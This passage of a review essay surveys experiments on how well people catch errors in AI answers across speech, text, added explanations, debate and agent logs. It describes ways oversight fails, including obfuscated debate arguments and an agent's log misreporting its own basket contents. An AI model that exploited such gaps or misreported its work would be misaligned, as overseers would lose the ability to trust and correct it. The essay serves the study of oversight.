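Readers and listeners scored almost the same when the evidence was one sentence long. When it was a paragraph, listeners scored seven points lower than readers (p < 0.01). If people favoured neither verdict, the paragraph scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 for reading and 1.1 for listening. The extra sentences seem to have raised readers' scores slightly and lowered listeners' scores.

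Over 85% of readers thought the paragraph was the right length, while nearly 65% of listeners thought it was too long. González and colleagues attribute this to the effort of holding spoken information in memory. A summary that packed more information into the same 15 seconds did not solve the problem. Its listeners were right 71.3% of the time, which suggests that density matters as well as duration.

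Many of the mistakes had little to do with the channel. For example, when asked how many baseball teams play in the National League, the system answered 30 and gave as evidence that 30 teams play in two leagues of 15. Many people accepted 30 after seeing or hearing it, even though the evidence contained the right answer, 15. In 60% to 65% of the errors, the evidence sounded plausible but didn't answer the question.

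When the system gave only its answer, about half of the listeners who suggested improvements wanted its voice to change with its certainty, which synthetic speech normally doesn't do. A developer could build this cue, for example by making the voice hesitant when the system's confidence is low. The cue would be valid only as long as the confidence matched how often the system was right and training on raters' preferences did not remove the hesitation.

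González and colleagues' system was much weaker than 2026 systems, and its errors were often apparent from the evidence it gave. Current systems write longer answers with fewer obvious faults. If the spoken paragraph was hard to judge because of its length, longer answers should make listening even harder. But readers might also miss subtle errors, and then they would do as badly as listeners.

### The experiment that is missing

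No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to text, speech or video and measured how well they could tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones in each format. González and colleagues scored people's actual verdicts on answers, but they did not test video, and the answers were only a few words long.

The missing experiment would need answers checked by experts, some of them with errors of different kinds, such as a wrong figure, a missing exception or a conclusion that doesn't follow. It should include answers written to be heard as well as answers written to be read, which would show whether listeners' problem is the voice or the wording. Some listeners should also see the text, because many products offer both speech and text. Systems that generate speech directly would need a separate group, since their voices might carry extra information.

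It would also have to be large. Suppose individual judges' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An experimenter would then need about 175 judges per channel for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two channels. With groups of 75, González and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about five points.

The experimenter would have to decide whether to give every judge the same number of answers or the same amount of time. At the speeds Broukhim and colleagues recorded, a reader judges about 46 pairs of answers an hour and a listener about 26. Even if both judged each answer equally well, the reader would catch more errors in the same time.

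## Experiments that show overseers more than the answer

Instead of a voice or a face, a developer can add material to an answer, such as the system's reasons, an argument for the opposite answer, or a log of the steps it took. In several experiments, the added material made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right, although an ideal judge could ignore whatever was useless.

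### Separate verdicts on used cars

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data into one verdict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge such a verdict better if they also see the system's verdict from each kind of data alone. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs and technical details such as mileage. Three car experts had decided the right answers.

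OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each price three times, first from the photographs, then from the technical details, and then from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Depending on their group, people also saw the two separate verdicts, a short explanation, or both. Each group had 60 people.

| Shown with the combined verdict | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
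|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated with the usual formulas, counting rejection of wrong advice as a hit and rejection of right advice as a false alarm. From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rose by five points, but d′ hardly changed. The higher c means that people were more willing to accept the advice, which raised their accuracy only because the advice was usually right. Someone who always followed it would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

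Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that they changed behaviour is stronger. People who saw them followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Explanations raised accuracy by about three points, a statistically significant gain. They also made people follow correct advice more often, but did not measurably change how often people rejected wrong advice.

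When the two separate verdicts agreed, seeing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign of correctness in this experiment. Participants could not have discovered this, since nobody told them which of their decisions were right. It is often sensible to trust a conclusion more when two appraisers reach it separately, but these verdicts both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people mistook this kind of agreement for extra evidence, even though they had been told to count only independent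 sources.

The result for conflicting verdicts is harder to interpret. Conflict may well predict errors in some real systems, and people might learn to use it as a warning if they saw how their decisions turned out. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts. They suggest showing these verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

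### Opposing arguments and online research

The participants in the car experiment could inspect the listing but not question the system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave judges more opportunity to investigate. The judges knew that the system was right most of the time but not always, which is roughly what most users of an AI system know.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The experimenters had tested an OpenAI language model on the questions beforehand and chosen each person's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly. Participants guessed, talked with a model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer.

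Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's original answers. Those who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly.

The arguments made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. When that answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001), and their accuracy was no lower when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. The result is still promising, because an overseer's main task is to catch the system's errors.

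Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception. Since the models in the study dated from 2023, current systems may also contradict themselves less often.

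The second study gave people more time and let them consult outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from the same four fields. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, gave a new estimate, searched the web for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

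The list of questions did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. It may have done harm, because in the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which was smaller and paid $15 for each correct answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better questions might have had a different effect.

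Web research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, even though those participants had a financial reason to be careful.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small for firm conclusions, but the scores raise the possibility that reading the AI's answer first holds some good researchers back.

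### Checking claims that matter

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have grown more confident in the whole answer each time they confirmed one of them.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. The task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in only one word, which was "klaku" in one and "krixa" in the other. GPT-4's answer explained the whole sentence, and its list of research questions included whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Someone who looks this up will find support for GPT-4's explanation, but both options begin with those words, so the finding doesn't help show which translation is better.

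Bayes' law gives the value of any such finding:

odds after = odds before × P(finding | answer right) / P(finding | answer wrong)

If a system is right 75% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1 before any checking. A check of the opening words is equally likely to confirm them whether the answer is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 75% after they are confirmed. A judge who wrongly thinks that only half of wrong answers would pass this check will double the odds to 6 to 1 and become 86% confident.

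Looking up the word that differs is a much better check. Suppose it exposes 60% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. An answer that passes is then 88% likely to be right, and one that fails is certainly wrong. A judge can usefully check material, rather than merely be reassured by it, if the result would probably differ between right and wrong answers.

If people estimated these ratios correctly, research would not on average increase their log-odds confidence in wrong answers, the measure Recchia and colleagues used. The increase therefore suggests that participants overvalued what they found. The available sources on some of these specialised questions may also have misled people without the necessary training.

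The formula also helps explain the car experiment. A language model can write a plausible reason for calling a price fair whether or not the price is fair. Mishra and colleagues note that the explanations in their experiment described how the system reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car.

The same standard applies when a tenant asks about a rent increase. The system could say it consulted the current law whether or not its answer is right. A link to the relevant section lets a tenant who opens it compare the number of days and look for an exception. If the tenant only sees the link, it may be as reassuring as the unsupported statement.

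### Debates with human judges

A debate can direct a judge to the claims that matter, because each debater has a reason to expose the weakest part of the other's case. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges under this arrangement, and that judges did better still when the debaters had been optimised to persuade.

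Hiding the text from the judge gives the debaters knowledge the judge lacks, and the text also lets the experimenters determine the right answer. But the handicap is artificial, since the judge could overcome it by reading the text. An expert AI system's advantage over a layperson would be harder to remove. Carro and colleagues also report that when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates without a hidden text, judges did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly. The judges in that study were AI models rather than people.

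The single adviser in these comparisons is also easy to beat. The experimenters assign it the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will be right 50% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. An ordinary AI system instead gives the answer it favours, and GPT-4's answers in Recchia and colleagues' second study were right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

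Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI-written arguments. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn.

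| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it partly reflects the judges starting well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily differ by chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can make people doubt false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth.

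After a debate, people's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When the debate was about the statements being judged, 61.3% of judges were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could use the confident verdicts and send the other cases for further review. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, by contrast, research also increased people's confidence in wrong answers. The two studies differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that a debate presents judges with objections that people researching alone have to look for.

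Combining votes also helped. Groups that voted after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Small-group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Language models were less dependable judges, as debate helped some of them and made others worse.

Debaters can also add material that makes checking harder. AISI describes OpenAI experiments with human debaters in which dishonest players could win with ambiguous wording or with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that is very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. It relies on snapshots of a debater's earlier state, so the debater can't later change a word's meaning to suit the argument. A computer can store these snapshots for an AI debater, but experimenters can only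 approximate them with people. AISI notes that Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination, and lists replicating its benefit with human debaters as an open problem.

### Logs, screenshots and checklists

An AI agent can take many steps to complete a task, such as searching websites and filling in forms, and an overseer may have to check these steps as well as the result. Many agents log what they did, often with written reasons, summaries and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use such logs to find errors. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser.

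In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each gave the agent three tasks at once and could intervene when they wanted. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

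Another task was to order a pizza, and one participant added two side dishes. The log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The log was the agent's own account, while the browser showed the result directly. An overseer who reads only the log can check whether the account makes sense but can't compare it with the result.

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand and tested them on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written justification with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the task required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants decided whether answers from completed tasks were correct, and they could still open the full log.

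| | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Justification with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best but took longest. These figures are rough because each display had its own three tasks, and some may have been easier than others. Participants also explained their thinking aloud, which lengthened the times. For some tasks, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

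When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. They missed the most errors with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can follow the plan and still misread a price. But people also struggled when they could not see the process. They opened the full log eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the linked justification.

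In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
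| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found the same number of errors with both displays. The small gain in overall accuracy, from 72.9% to 77.1%, came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The checklist may have saved time, although the difference could be due to chance with so few people. More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the checklist, though this estimate is also imprecise.

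The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly logged as met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have added to people's confidence. A tick based on a separate check of the website would be better evidence, but the overseer would need to know which kind of tick it was.

All participants in the third study had both text and screenshots, so the results do not show which of the two helps more. Participants could also use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the better display. Several said they wouldn't make such an effort in everyday life.

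Other research also suggests that close checking is uncommon. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use AI agents. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, and watched it as it worked. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), interviews with 17 developers showed that they rely on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. In a preliminary study of 12 people, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe having paid less attention to an agent's work but had not necessarily noticed it at the time.

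In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent using websites with manipulative designs. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. Under this rule, a person who stops paying attention approves everything, so an organisation cannot tell from approvals alone whether anyone was checking. The experiment compared supervising the agent with doing the tasks oneself, so it does not show how recordings compare with written logs.

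*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also describes a comparison of strategies for overseeing agents that use a computer. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected how well they corrected them. A developer might therefore achieve more by making an agent ask before it takes a risky step than by improving the record that people read afterwards.

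Records of an agent's actions also usually leave out what the agent did not do. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted and what it had failed to find. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. In the aquarium task, every recorded step could be accurate and the answer still wrong, because the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and so did not qualify for the residents' price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.
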